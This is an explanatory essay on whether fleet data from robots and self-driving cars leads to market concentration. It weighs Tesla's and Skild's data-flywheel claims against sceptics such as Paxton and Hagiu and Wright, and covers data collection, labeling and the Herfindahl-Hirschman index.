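# Fleet data and market concentration in robotics and self-driving cars

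## How a deployed fleet becomes training data

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a self-driving car, a robot arm or a humanoid. These machines produce data while they work, such as camera images, joint positions, the software's commands and what happened next. A fleet is a group of machines that run the same software and send data to the same developer. The developer can use the data to improve the software and then update every machine in the fleet.

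Fleet data is of commercial interest because it could create a feedback loop, which engineers call a data flywheel. A larger fleet collects more data, more data may lead to better machines, and better machines may win customers, which enlarges the fleet again. If every step works, the firm with the largest fleet could pull ahead of its rivals and end up with most of the market, but some steps are much less reliable than others.

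### Why robots are short of data

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what it senses into what it does. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) writes the policy as π(A | o, g), the probability it assigns to a short sequence of next movements A, given an observation o (camera images and the robot's joint positions) and a written instruction g. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take images and an instruction and output robot movements. Engineers train them on examples, adjusting the network until its output is close to the correct one.

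Developers can train a language model on any piece of text by hiding the continuation and having the model predict it. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) notes that GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that the research group Epoch AI put the total stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens. No public stock of robot data is nearly that large. Online video is of limited help, because a video of someone folding a shirt contains no motor commands or force measurements.

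So companies and laboratories have had to make the data, most often by teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot from a distance, either to get work done or to record training examples. Potter notes that every hour of data requires a robot and a person, that the operator often cannot feel the object, and that, as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting 76,000 recordings, totaling 350 hours, for DROID, a well-known academic dataset.

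According to the roboticist Ken Goldberg, the largest teleoperation datasets amounted to about a year of robot experience, while a person would need some 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that go into a large vision-language model. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) argues that conventional engineering can close this gap. According to an abstract that NYU published for a talk on the same subject, the idea is to build robots that are useful enough for industry to buy now and let them collect data on the job.

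The one-year figure quickly became outdated. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data and declared that robotics was no longer limited by data. By the time of the company's *GEN-1*, the dataset had reached half a million hours, or about 57 years of round-the-clock recording. Goldberg's 100,000 years is still more than a thousand times larger. But hours of handling objects are not really comparable to hours of reading, and nobody knows how many hours of handling a general-purpose robot needs. For market concentration, it matters more that one company owns the half-million hours.

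### One dropped box, from log to update

Suppose a warehouse robot lifts a box with a loose lid, and the box slips out of the gripper. Much has to happen before the other robots in the fleet handle such boxes better.

The robot's computer must have kept a usable record. *Physical AI* recommends recording the policy version, the inputs, the raw output, the command after safety filtering, the movement the arm made, and the reason the attempt ended. The reason is easy to neglect, but it matters because a box can end up on the floor when the policy gives up, a safety system stops the arm, a worker hits the emergency button or a motor fails, and the lesson is different in each case.

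The fleet then uploads only some of what it records, because most of it is not worth the bandwidth. *Physical AI* describes an imagined fleet that opens drawers in office kitchens. Those robots upload every human takeover and every pull whose force falls outside the expected range, but only a sample of the routine successes. Cars are selective too. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* describes video clips of several megabytes that the company collects "only in limited scenarios". It also lists a collision and a software failure among the events that can trigger the car to generate data, which may stay in the car, go to Tesla's servers, or both. For the box, the trigger could be a sudden loss of weight at the gripper.

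At headquarters, software or staff must then pick out the useful clips. The robotaxi company Waymo uses a model called the Critic to search its driving logs for poor behaviour, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A good selector also removes near-duplicates, because forty clips of the same carton slipping in the same way are little more useful than one.

The clip now needs a label, but a label alone is usually not enough. "Failed" records that something went wrong, not what the arm should have done. The classic remedy is an intervention, in which a human takes over from, or corrects, a machine that is failing or about to fail. If a worker takes control as the lid starts to give and moves the gripper to the bottom of the box, the log also shows what the arm should have done. *Physical AI* recommends keeping the whole sequence, from warning signs through takeover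 and correction to the outcome. If the log includes only the smooth part after the takeover, the human's work can be mistaken for the policy's.

Developers have found ways to reduce the need for these corrections. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, where up to 96 robots share one policy, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure, searches the fleet's successful runs for similar moments, and gives those moments extra weight in training. People still mark each run as a success or a failure and reset the scene. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines human interventions with the robots' own attempts on a fleet of 16, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that tends to end in success. Waymo generates better alternatives to the driving its Critic flags and trains on those.

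Retraining mixes the new examples with old ones so that the policy does not get worse at other tasks as it improves at loose lids. Replaying the old log is a weak test of the retrained policy, because that policy would have moved the robot differently and the cameras would then have seen different things. Engineers therefore test it in simulation and then on real boxes, preferably at sites that contributed no training data, and keep it only if it beats the current version there. These trials take a long time because even twenty lifts in a row without a drop show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

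Release requirements are stricter where a mistake can kill someone. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant software updates, among other changes. Once an update passes, developers typically release it in stages. A robot in another city then handles a loose lid better, even if it has never encountered one.

Driving fleets follow the same loop, but their data comes in two kinds. Software drives supervised miles while a human in the car is responsible and ready to take over. On driverless miles, nobody in the car is responsible for driving. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) covered nearly 2 billion supervised miles in 2025, according to Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, while Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts Waymo's running total of autonomous miles at 200 million. The totals are hard to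 compare. A supervising driver who grabs the wheel supplies a correction at no extra cost, but also cuts the event short, so nobody finds out what the software would have done. A driverless car continues until the event ends. Waymo maintains that no amount of simulation, manual driving or test-driver operation can replace that experience. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about truncated events seems right.

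### Where the loop breaks

Most of what a working machine records is routine. A robot that lifts the same carton ten thousand times adds ten thousand records to the log but barely improves the policy. *Physical AI* makes the general point that the number of samples can grow without expanding the range of what a robot can do. Fleet size is therefore a poor proxy for useful data. Five hundred robots in varied warehouses could easily give a developer more useful data than five thousand in identical ones.

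The next problem is labeling the data. Early flywheels concentrated on grasping because a robot can tell whether it is holding something. Occasionally a workplace has records that can supply the labels. For *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025), Grannen, Pan and colleagues sent a robot through Stanford's East Asia Library for two weeks to photograph 2,103 shelves. A vision-language model read the spines, and software checked each reading against the library's catalogue and the order of the books, discarding those that did not match. Retraining on the rest raised the model's accuracy at identifying books from 32.0% to 71.8%. Few jobs have a catalogue to check against. For a folded shirt or a tidied kitchen, a person or another model has to judge the result, and the expense grows with the fleet. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) calls fully automated data loops "very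 rare".

Customers may also refuse to share data. Tesla describes its Fleet Learning programme as opt-in, with a switch in the car's menu, so fewer cars contribute this kind of data than are on the road. Warehouse and factory owners may refuse because footage of a packing line can reveal what a company ships and how fast. Robotaxi operators that run their own cars have an advantage here because they have no private owner to ask.

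Finally, customers have to be willing to pay for the improvement. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) includes this condition in its economic model, where data helps a firm by raising what customers are willing to pay, but data beyond a certain threshold adds nothing. A warehouse that already loses very few boxes may choose its next robots on price or on how fast a technician arrives. In that case, the improvement doesn't bring in the sales that would supply more data, even though every engineering step worked. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can't* excerpts a magazine article on the same research, in which Hagiu describes the common belief among executives that customer data brings in more customers, and so more data, until competitors are marginal, and adds that "this thinking is usually wrong".

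Even when a link is broken, the data still helps the robot drop fewer boxes. But having the largest fleet no longer helps a company get a larger one.

### Four advantages of size

People often use "data advantage" to mean something else, and a large robot maker may have four separate advantages at once.

The dropped box is a case of across-user learning, in which data from one customer improves the product for all customers. Hagiu and Wright's example is Google Maps, where data on each driver's movements improves the traffic predictions that everyone sees. Across-user learning is the only one of the four that is a data flywheel in the full sense, because one customer's data makes the product more attractive to the next customer.

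Within-user learning improves the product only for the customer who supplied the data. A smart thermostat learns one household's habits, and a warehouse robot might learn the layout of one building and the quirks of its conveyor. A rival's machine would have to learn these from scratch, so customers lose more by switching the longer they have used the product. A firm can keep its customers this way without gaining any advantage in attracting new ones.

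Production tends to get cheaper with practice, and the ten-thousandth robot arm may cost much less to build than the hundredth. Economists call this learning-by-doing. It lets the larger firm cut its price whether or not its robots record any data.

Ordinary network effects arise when customers want to deal with one another. A telephone is more useful when more people own one, and a marketplace is more useful to buyers when it has more sellers. Robots have little of this effect by nature, since an arm doesn't lift better just because the factory next door bought the same model, although outside developers writing software for a popular robot would add some. Across-user learning differs because a robot maker that lost all its customers would still have its data and the policy it had trained, whereas a telephone network without customers would be worthless.

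Hagiu and Wright (2021) conclude in *Data-enabled learning* that an advantage in data is less durable than one based on a network of users. Customers of a data-driven product care about how well it works, not who else uses it, so a rival can narrow the gap by buying data or writing better algorithms. A company trying to catch up with a telephone network, by contrast, has to win over its callers.

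### What counts as concentration

In a winner-take-most market, one or two firms make most of the sales for a long time, and new firms find it hard to enter. High market shares alone do not meet this definition. New industries often have a dominant firm simply because it arrived first, and some of those firms are gone ten years later.

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives larger firms extra weight, so the leader in this example contributes about two thirds of the 3,800 with half of the sales.

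The index has two limitations that matter for robots and cars. It measures concentration at a single moment, so a market whose leader changes every two years can score the same as one whose leader hasn't changed in twenty. It also depends on the market's boundaries. If two cities of equal size each have a single, different robotaxi company, the combined market scores 5,000, but the market available to a passenger in either city scores 10,000.

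The subject raises three main questions. Does fleet data concentrate the market, or do the weak links in the loop and the other advantages of size determine which firms win? Does the race to collect that data make the machines safer, or does it push firms to deploy them too early? What can rules do about market concentration and safety?

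## The case that fleet data will leave one or two winners

People who expect fleet data to concentrate the market usually accept that most of it is worthless. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, estimates that Tesla's cars can produce 500 years of driving data every day, but calls most of it boring. The small remainder matters, and a firm with few machines will almost never record it. In The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026), Abhinav Gupta, president of the robot-software company Skild AI, concludes that "whoever has the deployment advantage will also get the data advantage".

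In its strongest form, the argument is that useful failures are rare, so only large fleets record many of them. Fleet operators keep the recordings private, while the software improved with that data reaches every machine in the fleet at once. Customers pay most for the last gains in reliability, which depend on those rare failures.

### Rare failures

Elluswamy's best example is a car that skids into a barrier on a busy road. The Tesla behind it starts braking while the car is still changing lanes, because the car is turning more sharply than a lane change requires. Nobody could safely stage this scene for training in so much traffic. Events like it are very rare for any one driver but happen somewhere in a large fleet every day.

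Larger fleets encounter rare events far more often. Tesla's customers were driving about 29 million miles a day with FSD engaged in spring 2026, according to the car site Carscoops. At that rate, an event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about three times a day. A newcomer with 100 test cars, each covering 200 miles a day, would wait 500 days on average for one example, and would then need more examples to test whether retraining the software had worked.

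As the software improves, it takes more driving to find each failure. A million miles of driving yields a hundred failures to learn from if a car fails every 10,000 miles, but only one if it fails every million. Tesla's executives described this problem in April 2025, in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Elluswamy said that test cars in Austin could go many days without a critical intervention, which made it hard to know whether a new version was better or worse. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, added that an average person takes about a year to drive 10,000 miles, so a company that wants a year's worth of failures within a month needs a lot of cars. A small fleet may therefore be enough to build an impressive prototype but not a finished product.

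Tesla has another reason to want many examples. Its software is a single neural network that turns recent video and other signals, roughly two billion tokens by Elluswamy's estimate, into a steering angle and an acceleration. With so much input and so little output, the network can easily learn a false cue, such as a shadow that happened to appear in several training clips where the car braked. Varied examples of the same danger make false cues easier to rule out.

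Wang and colleagues, several of whom work for the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, make a similar case for robots. They argue that any one robot encounters only a small part of the conditions its policy must handle, while a fleet covers many more objects, places and instructions. They conclude that deployment can become a source of training data, with each added robot improving the shared policy. Their 16 robots averaged a 95% success rate on eight tasks, including brewing tea and restocking groceries. That is a good result for a laboratory, but a robot that fails one time in twenty still needs somebody nearby. The experiment supports the first part of the argument, that pooled experience helps, but doesn't show what happens close to full reliability. The researchers don't discuss market shares, and their experiment provides no evidence about them.

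### Why the lead would stay with its owner

A large collection of recorded rare failures protects a firm only if rivals can't get the same benefit some other way. The firm keeps the recordings on its own servers, but anyone can study its cars on public roads. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, note that rivals can copy an improvement they can see, such as a new feature in an app, without having the data behind it. Driving skill is harder to copy this way. A rival could buy a Tesla and film how it behaves, but it would wait just as long as with its own car to record a rare event, such as another car skidding in front of it.

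On this view, simulation widens the lead of a company with a large fleet, because a good simulator is itself a product of fleet data. Tesla uses simulation a great deal. Elluswamy describes a network that generates video for all eight of a car's cameras, which Tesla uses to test new software on past failures and to create dangerous situations that the fleet may never have met. Tesla trains this network on recordings that pair what the cameras saw with how the car moved, and a large fleet produces those in bulk. Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk* reports that Paul Beisel, who used to work at Apple and the carmaker Rivian, called it "deeply naive" to expect a rival to catch up mainly through simulation and limited driving.

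The improvement also has to work everywhere, or each city could end up with a different winner. Musk claimed in 2025 that once Tesla's software worked in a few American cities, it would work in any of them, subject only to regulators' approval. Elluswamy pointed to China, where the supervised software performed well after training on very little Chinese data. Musk conceded that cars in snowy regions might benefit from local parameters.

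Skild AI wants to pool data across different kinds of robot as well. It makes no robots itself but sells a single policy, the Skild Brain, for other firms' arms, forklifts and humanoids, because, as Gupta explains, no single task or type of robot produces enough data. ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, two established manufacturers, are building it into their machines. If this works, dozens of robot brands could run the same software. A Herfindahl-Hirschman index calculated from sales of robot arms would then show healthy competition, even though one company had a near-monopoly on the software that controls them.

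### The last fraction of reliability

Hagiu and Wright, who are generally doubtful about data advantages, explain that being nearly as good as the leader can still be worth very little. This weakens the objection that data has diminishing returns and that a rival with a tenth of the miles may therefore be nearly as good.

Hagiu and Wright contrast a smart thermostat with a driving system. The thermostat quickly learns what temperature its owner likes at each time of day, after which more data adds almost nothing, and its errors cause only mild discomfort. Nest sold the first such thermostat but now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell. A driving system's accuracy can also improve quickly at first and slowly later. In their example of the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, a moderate number of miles might bring 90% accuracy, but 99% takes many more, and 99.99% takes more still.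 The system's economic value, however, may stay low until accuracy is very close to 100%, and then jump because the system has become safe enough to deploy widely without further training.

Some invented numbers illustrate the jump. Suppose a driving system handles 90% of difficult situations after a million miles, and every tenfold increase in miles cuts its failure rate to a tenth. It reaches 99.9% after 100 million miles and 99.99% after a billion. If a car needs 99.99% to drive without a human in it, a firm with a billion miles can run driverless taxis. A rival with 100 million miles is less than a tenth of a percentage point behind, but still has to pay somebody to sit in every car.

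Robots have a similar threshold. A robot that gets stuck every hour needs an attendant, whose wage may cancel most of the saving, while one that gets stuck once a month can share a technician with the rest of the building. In *Deployment Data as Robot Moat*, the research firm Sacra expects that the winner will often be the team that starts with a general policy that works 80% of the time and retrains it on a customer's own failures until it works on every shift.

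Hagiu and Wright argue that edge cases also keep data useful for longer. An old recording of a dust storm keeps its value because dust storms look much the same from year to year, while data on people's taste in films goes out of date as their taste changes. They conclude that customer data gives a company a strong position only when the data is proprietary, its value is high and lasting, it has few substitutes, and rivals can't easily copy the improvements it leads to. The case for concentration is essentially that driving, and perhaps robotics, meets all of these conditions.

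Being able to remove the driver helps a leader most while no other firm can do it. Once a second firm can, passengers may not care which of two very safe cars they get into, and the jump in value no longer gives the leader an advantage. Someone who expects one or two winners would reply that by then the leader will have filled the best cities with its cars, and that passengers and regulators will have come to expect its safety record rather than the minimum needed to remove the driver. Formal models, including Hagiu and Wright's, examine whether such a head start can last.

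### Musk's 10 billion miles

On 8 January 2026 Musk wrote on X, in reply to Beisel, that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" before cars can safely drive themselves unsupervised, adding that "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." The chipmaker Nvidia had just presented its own driving technology for carmakers, and Tesla's supporters were arguing that Nvidia was far behind on real-world training, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Musk thought Nvidia would find the first 99% easy and the rest "super hard".

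Tesla had about 7.18 billion miles at the time, according to *Tesla AI self driving milestone*. Ten years earlier, Musk had estimated in Tesla's *Master Plan, Part Deux* that worldwide regulatory approval would require around 6 billion miles. Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) treats the new figure of 10 billion as a retreat from the old one. That is a little unfair, since the old figure was for persuading regulators and the new one is for training software, but Musk's post didn't explain how he arrived at 10 billion.

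If the number is even roughly right, it is an enormous barrier to entry. A company with 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need about 137 years to reach it, while Tesla, at its spring 2026 rate, would need less than one year. Only a firm whose software already runs in very many customers' cars could collect miles that fast, and few such firms exist. Mobileye is a candidate. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, although that count doesn't show how much useful video the uploads contain.

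The statement is less precise than it looks because Musk didn't specify whether miles on an empty motorway count as much as miles in a city, or whether supervised miles count as much as driverless ones. He also said the 10 billion miles were "needed", not that they would be enough. Tesla's failure to offer a general unsupervised version when its fleet passed that mark in early May 2026 is therefore embarrassing but doesn't refute the claim. The claim would be wrong if a competitor's cars drove safely without a human after far fewer miles.

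### How far the companies go

Robot makers describe deployment data as a "moat", the investors' term for a lasting defence against rivals, but they rarely predict a monopoly explicitly. Mike Xia, the chief executive of Anvil Robotics, used the word to Sacra about companies that collect data with their customers. Skild AI's *Announcing Series C* (2026) says, in a section called "The Skild Data Flywheel", that each deployment helps to improve performance across the fleet. Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, went further in The Robot Report, describing a model that improves "with every single deployment". That seems unlikely to hold for the fiftieth robot doing the same job in the same kind of warehouse.

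Investors are an audience for these statements. Skild's announcement reported a $1.4 billion investment at a valuation above $14 billion, when the company's revenue had recently grown from zero to about $30 million. Investors who pay that much need a reason to think that competitors won't take the business away, so companies have an incentive to claim a data flywheel.

Sankaet Pathak, who runs Foundation, a rival maker of humanoid robots, considers Tesla's data excellent but confined to roads. If Tesla had equivalent data for indoor work, he told Sacra in *Indoor Work Data Is the Moat*, "they would pretty much win". Foundation needs investors, and it benefits if they believe the decisive data has yet to be collected. His concession is still notable, because few chief executives volunteer that a competitor could win with one more dataset.

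Musk has made the boldest prediction of market share, but it rests mainly on manufacturing, not data. When a shareholder asked in 2025 whether robotaxis were a winner-take-most market, he guessed that Tesla would have "99% market share or something ridiculous". He said that a Tesla costs perhaps a quarter as much as a Waymo car and that Tesla builds in very high volume. Tesla would have both advantages even if its cars recorded no data.

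### What should happen if the argument is right

If this argument is right, the quality gap between the leader and its followers should widen or at least persist. The gap should be larger in unusual situations, where the leader has thousands of examples and the followers have a handful, than in everyday driving or routine lifting. If companies with small fleets keep closing the gap, data on rare failures is either less important than the argument requires or easier to get.

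If this argument is right, well-funded newcomers with good engineers should produce convincing demonstrations but then be unable to take the human out of the car or the attendant off the factory floor. Nvidia and the carmakers that use its technology are a fair test of this prediction, since Musk chose them as the example.

Leaders should also refuse to sell their recordings, because a buyer could use them to catch up. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have modelled this kind of hoarding. Leaders can still gain from selling the finished software, which brings in revenue and, in Skild's case, more data. If a leader licensed its raw recordings cheaply, it would show that it didn't think they gave it much protection from competitors.

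In robotics, firms that train their models on data from many customers should gain a lead over firms that don't. According to Sacra's *Robotics Shift to Data Flywheels*, the start-up Dyna uses data from its working robots in nightly updates, while ABB says it does not use customer data to develop its models. ABB's robot arms may still sell well because the company has factories, distributors and a huge installed base. But Sacra predicts that more of the profit will move from the arms to the software that learns, provided that the data keeps making robots better at real work.

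It is much less clear which company the argument favors. In October 2026 Musk said that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla reported 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in one week. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo was averaging 3.9 million a week across the United States, about seven times Tesla's best week. Tesla has by far the larger fleet if supervised miles count, but Waymo has the larger one if only driverless miles do. Supporters need to commit to one measure in advance, because otherwise they can credit fleet data with either company's victory.

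## The case that a fleet-data lead is small or short-lived

Sceptics mostly agree that robots and cars improve by learning from their rare failures, but they doubt that deploying machines is a good way to collect those failures, or that the lessons from one job help much with the next. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, the roboticist Chris Paxton accepts that real-world data is scarce, but argues that the data from most deployments is "almost certainly less valuable than you think it is".

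### Reliable robots see little that is new

Paxton argues that the easiest way to make a robot reliable enough for real work also makes its data of little use for training it, or any other robot, to do a different job. Most real jobs need a robot that succeeds at least 97% to 99.9% of the time, and the easiest way to get there is to narrow the task, for example to one kind of part that always arrives in the same tray. A robot working under those conditions rarely encounters anything new.

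Xiaomi's robot for fitting self-tapping nuts succeeded 90.2% of the time at first and 98% about four months later. Failures fell from 98 per thousand attempts to 20, so the robot now takes about five times as long to produce as many failures. A large fleet can make up for that, since a thousand such robots, each fitting a thousand nuts a day, would fail 20,000 times a day. But all of those failures would occur in the same task, fitting nuts.

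Paxton adds that a robot at work never fully explores a failure. If a nut goes in crooked, somebody fixes it and production continues, whereas an engineer in a laboratory could repeat the same awkward angle fifty times with small changes. For the narrowest jobs, the developer may not need customers' data. Paxton gives the example of a Sanctuary AI plug-insertion task that varies so little that engineers can cover nearly every variation in training.

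The case for concentration assumes that a robot can already do the job except in rare cases. That describes driving fairly well. But Paxton, borrowing a phrase from Sumedh Sontakke, says robotics as a whole has a "long and fat" tail of unsolved problems, meaning that there are very many and each comes up often. A general-purpose robot mostly needs to learn new tasks, and a fleet doing one task doesn't provide data on them.

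Paxton cites similar points by Kyle Vedder of the robot-software company Physical Intelligence. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* explains why web text was such good training data for language models. Once engineers had removed the duplicates, almost every new page contained something new, even if it was only a new kind of typing error. Vedder calls this a "Novelty Pump". A robot that fits nuts all day provides very little novelty. Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation followed by practice in simulation. Neither step requires data from paying customers.

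*Capability vs. Deployability* (Tinelli and Paxton, 2026) describes the same trade-off from the buyer's side. Industrial customers want a machine that runs 99.5% of the time, fails gracefully and can be maintained without its inventors on site. Engineers can make a general policy more predictable by giving it "tunnel vision", so that it responds only to what matters for the job, but the policy can then do less. Much of what factories are adopting now was already possible ten or twenty years ago.

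### Counting the states

Paxton counts a robot's possible states to show how much there is to explore. A two-armed robot on wheels needs 18 numbers to describe its position: three for where the base stands and which way it faces, one for the height of the torso, six for the position and angle of each hand, and one for how far each gripper is open. Every loose object adds six more. If each number can take only ten values, a scene with N objects has 10^(18+6N) possible states. That is 10^24 with one object, 10^48 with five and 10^78 with ten, which is close to the number of atoms in the known universe.

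No fleet could visit more than a tiny fraction of these states. A million robots, each recording ten new states a second, would collect about 3 × 10^14 in a year. With a single object on the table, that is one state in three billion. With ten objects, the fraction is effectively zero, even for a fleet a thousand times larger.

Nobody can learn to handle objects by trying every possible state, but the number of states doesn't show that fleet data is of little use, because a learned policy can generalize from the states it has seen. A policy that has picked up cups on the left and right of a table can usually pick up one in the middle. The count also includes states that are equivalent or impossible. Moving the robot and the cup a meter together changes their coordinates but not the task, and two mugs can't occupy the same space. Language models learned to write despite a similarly large number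 of possibilities. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^4,699 sequences of a thousand words, and the models trained on a tiny fraction of them.

Paxton acknowledges that the useful part of the space is fairly small, and worries more about missing a region of it that turns out to matter. How much such a gap matters depends on how far a policy generalizes beyond its training data, which only experiments can show. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. That result is impressive, but it shows transfer between machines rather than between tasks. Tinelli and Paxton agree that some knowledge also carries over between tasks, but they describe today's data as covering "discrete islands" of what a robot might need to do.

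### Seven limits on a data advantage

Hagiu and Wright raise similar doubts about data-driven businesses in general. They give seven reasons why a company with more data than its rivals may not keep its advantage. Most of their examples are software and household gadgets, but all seven reasons apply to some robots or cars.

1. Customers may care more about something else. People choose a television for its picture, however well it recommends programmes, and they may choose a robot lawnmower for its battery and price, however neatly it has learned to cut the edges.
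2. More data may soon add very little. A robot vacuum cleaner that has learned from ten thousand homes has probably met most kinds of table leg, so a rival can do nearly as well with a modest number of homes.
3. Data can go out of date. If a robot maker switches to a gripper that senses touch, recordings from the old gripper lack the signal that the new policy relies on.
4. A firm with less data may have more to gain from the next customer. A new robotaxi company with a better algorithm could learn more from each ride than the leader does, which would justify selling rides more cheaply until it caught up.
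5. Rivals can copy an improvement they can see. If a packing robot has learned to shake a bag open before filling it, a competitor can teach its own robot the trick without first failing on hundreds of bags.
6. Other data may do instead. The Tokyo start-up VAAK acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video to train software that spots shoplifters, but other start-ups can get similar video. Simulation, video of people at work and open datasets might do the same for robots.
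7. The data may help only the customer who supplied it. A home robot that has learned where one family keeps its plates is no better for the neighbours.

Several of these limits don't apply to self-driving cars, because recordings of rare events stay useful and driving skill is hard to copy. But a company that leads in self-driving is as vulnerable as any other leader to a newcomer with a better algorithm or another source of data.

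Hagiu and Wright also warn against assuming that a huge dataset will be useful for a related purpose. When some people suggested that Google could easily beat x.ai, whose software arranged meetings by email, because Google had everyone's calendars and messages, x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, replied that Google had "no data set, as in zero". Those messages contained no examples of a software agent negotiating with a human. Billions of miles of road video may be similarly unhelpful to a robot loading a dishwasher. Mortensen's reasoning also gives some support to the opposing case, because data on how people respond to an agent can only come from deploying it.

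### Driving and homes

Paxton makes an exception for driving, a single task valuable enough to justify collecting data endlessly. But Paxton argues that even in driving, Tesla's miles alone didn't produce a driverless taxi, and that its taxis in Austin still needed human drivers to step in. The Austin example is out of date, since Tesla's cars there now cover some driverless miles.

The dilemma also doesn't arise in driving, because the owner sits in the car. Tesla could rely on customers to catch its software's mistakes, so it could let them use the software on all sorts of roads instead of narrowing the task to make the product acceptable. A factory would have to pay someone to supervise its robot this way, so it probably wouldn't buy one.

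Homes are the other exception, because robots there keep encountering new objects and messes. Weave Robotics and 1X can put robots in homes before the robots are reliable, since a remote operator takes over when a robot can't do something. The operator has the same role as the supervising driver in a Tesla, except that the company pays the operator. Tinelli and Paxton point out that teleoperation hurts the economics of a deployment and needs a constant, very fast connection. Paxton also calls this kind of on-demand help an "excruciating" way to collect the right data.

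Some warehouses may belong on the list too. The robotics company Nomagic argues that nobody can predict edge cases, so robots have to encounter them on the job. It has collected millions of them in its "Library of Chaos", and uses a vision-language-action model to resolve selected ones at a paying customer's site. Nomagic sells this approach, so its view isn't neutral. But a warehouse whose stock changes every week offers more novelty than an assembly line, and Paxton's argument is weaker for such warehouses.

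### Why followers may catch up quickly

Even in homes, a fleet may matter less than it seemed to a few years ago. Eric Jang, who left 1X in January 2026, used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes, much as Tesla collected driving data from customers' cars. He abandons that view in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026). Developers now train on broad data that can look quite different from their own robot's, including video filmed from a person's point of view, and add a small amount from the robot itself. A polished demonstration takes less than ten hours of the robot's own data.

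The broad data isn't tied to one robot's hardware, so Jang expects collecting this kind of data to benefit every laboratory. He also notes that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, general models that millions of people use for other things, are starting to do robot tasks "quite competently". Their developers didn't need a robot fleet to achieve this.

Even companies that promote a data flywheel need data from outside their fleets to start it. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* reports that Skild's Deepak Pathak sees a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots must do some useful work before deployment yields good data, but reaching that point probably takes a lot of data. Later companies can try whatever method the first one uses to get past this stage.

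They may not even have to train a general policy. Physical Intelligence (2026) wrote in February that anyone with an idea for a robot product still had to build the controllers, the data pipeline and the models before starting on the product. By October, the company was offering its latest models online in a test version, and customers could retrain them on their own data and run them on their own robots.

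All this makes it easier to build a first product, but that product may be far from dependable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, estimates that robot technologies need ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine (99.99%, then 99.999%). If that improvement comes from years in the field, newcomers can't skip it, and firms whose machines are already at work would keep their lead for a long time. But latecomers would get most of the improvement too if it comes from better components and methods that anyone can buy.

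### Who pools the data

Paxton is fairly optimistic about general-purpose robots. Developers may learn little from each deployment, but the number of robots is growing every year, and Paxton expects their combined data to produce general skill as long as the robots do interesting things and developers can use and share the recorded data.

The best reply to the sceptics' view of competition is that a single company might pool the data. If companies share data widely, general skill becomes available to everyone and no single fleet matters much. But a software supplier that collects data from hundreds of specialized deployments could gain a lead that no robot maker could get from its own task, and Skild AI is openly trying to do this. Paxton's argument is therefore much stronger against a company with many identical robots than against one that learns from many different robots.

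### A market of specialists

The sceptics' view implies that many specialized firms will share the market. Some investors are already funding such firms. *Physical AI: The Economics of Putting Robots to Work*, by the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, reports that Andreessen Horowitz led a $1.7 billion investment in Atoms, Travis Kalanick's industrial AI company. Kalanick thinks humanoids suit "low-scale tasks in human environments" and that industry needs machines built for one job. Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, expects individual robots to become commodities in both cost and ability, so robotics companies will have to earn their money by coordinating large numbers of them.

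Robotics can have many specialists and still have little competition. If every robot job had its own monopolist, the industry as a whole would look competitive, but a customer who needed boxes packed would have only one supplier. Paxton's dilemma limits how far a lead spreads from one task to the next, but it gives no reason to expect the leader in box packing to lose that lead. Whether it does depends more on Hagiu and Wright's seven limits and on how fast followers learn.

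Jang expects competitors to catch up quickly. In April 2026 he predicted that the first two or three general-purpose home robots would go on sale in October 2027, and that a dozen or more companies in China and the United States would swiftly follow. He expects the first robots to interest only a few thousand enthusiasts, so a large number of early entrants would be weak evidence of who can later make a robot that people rely on.

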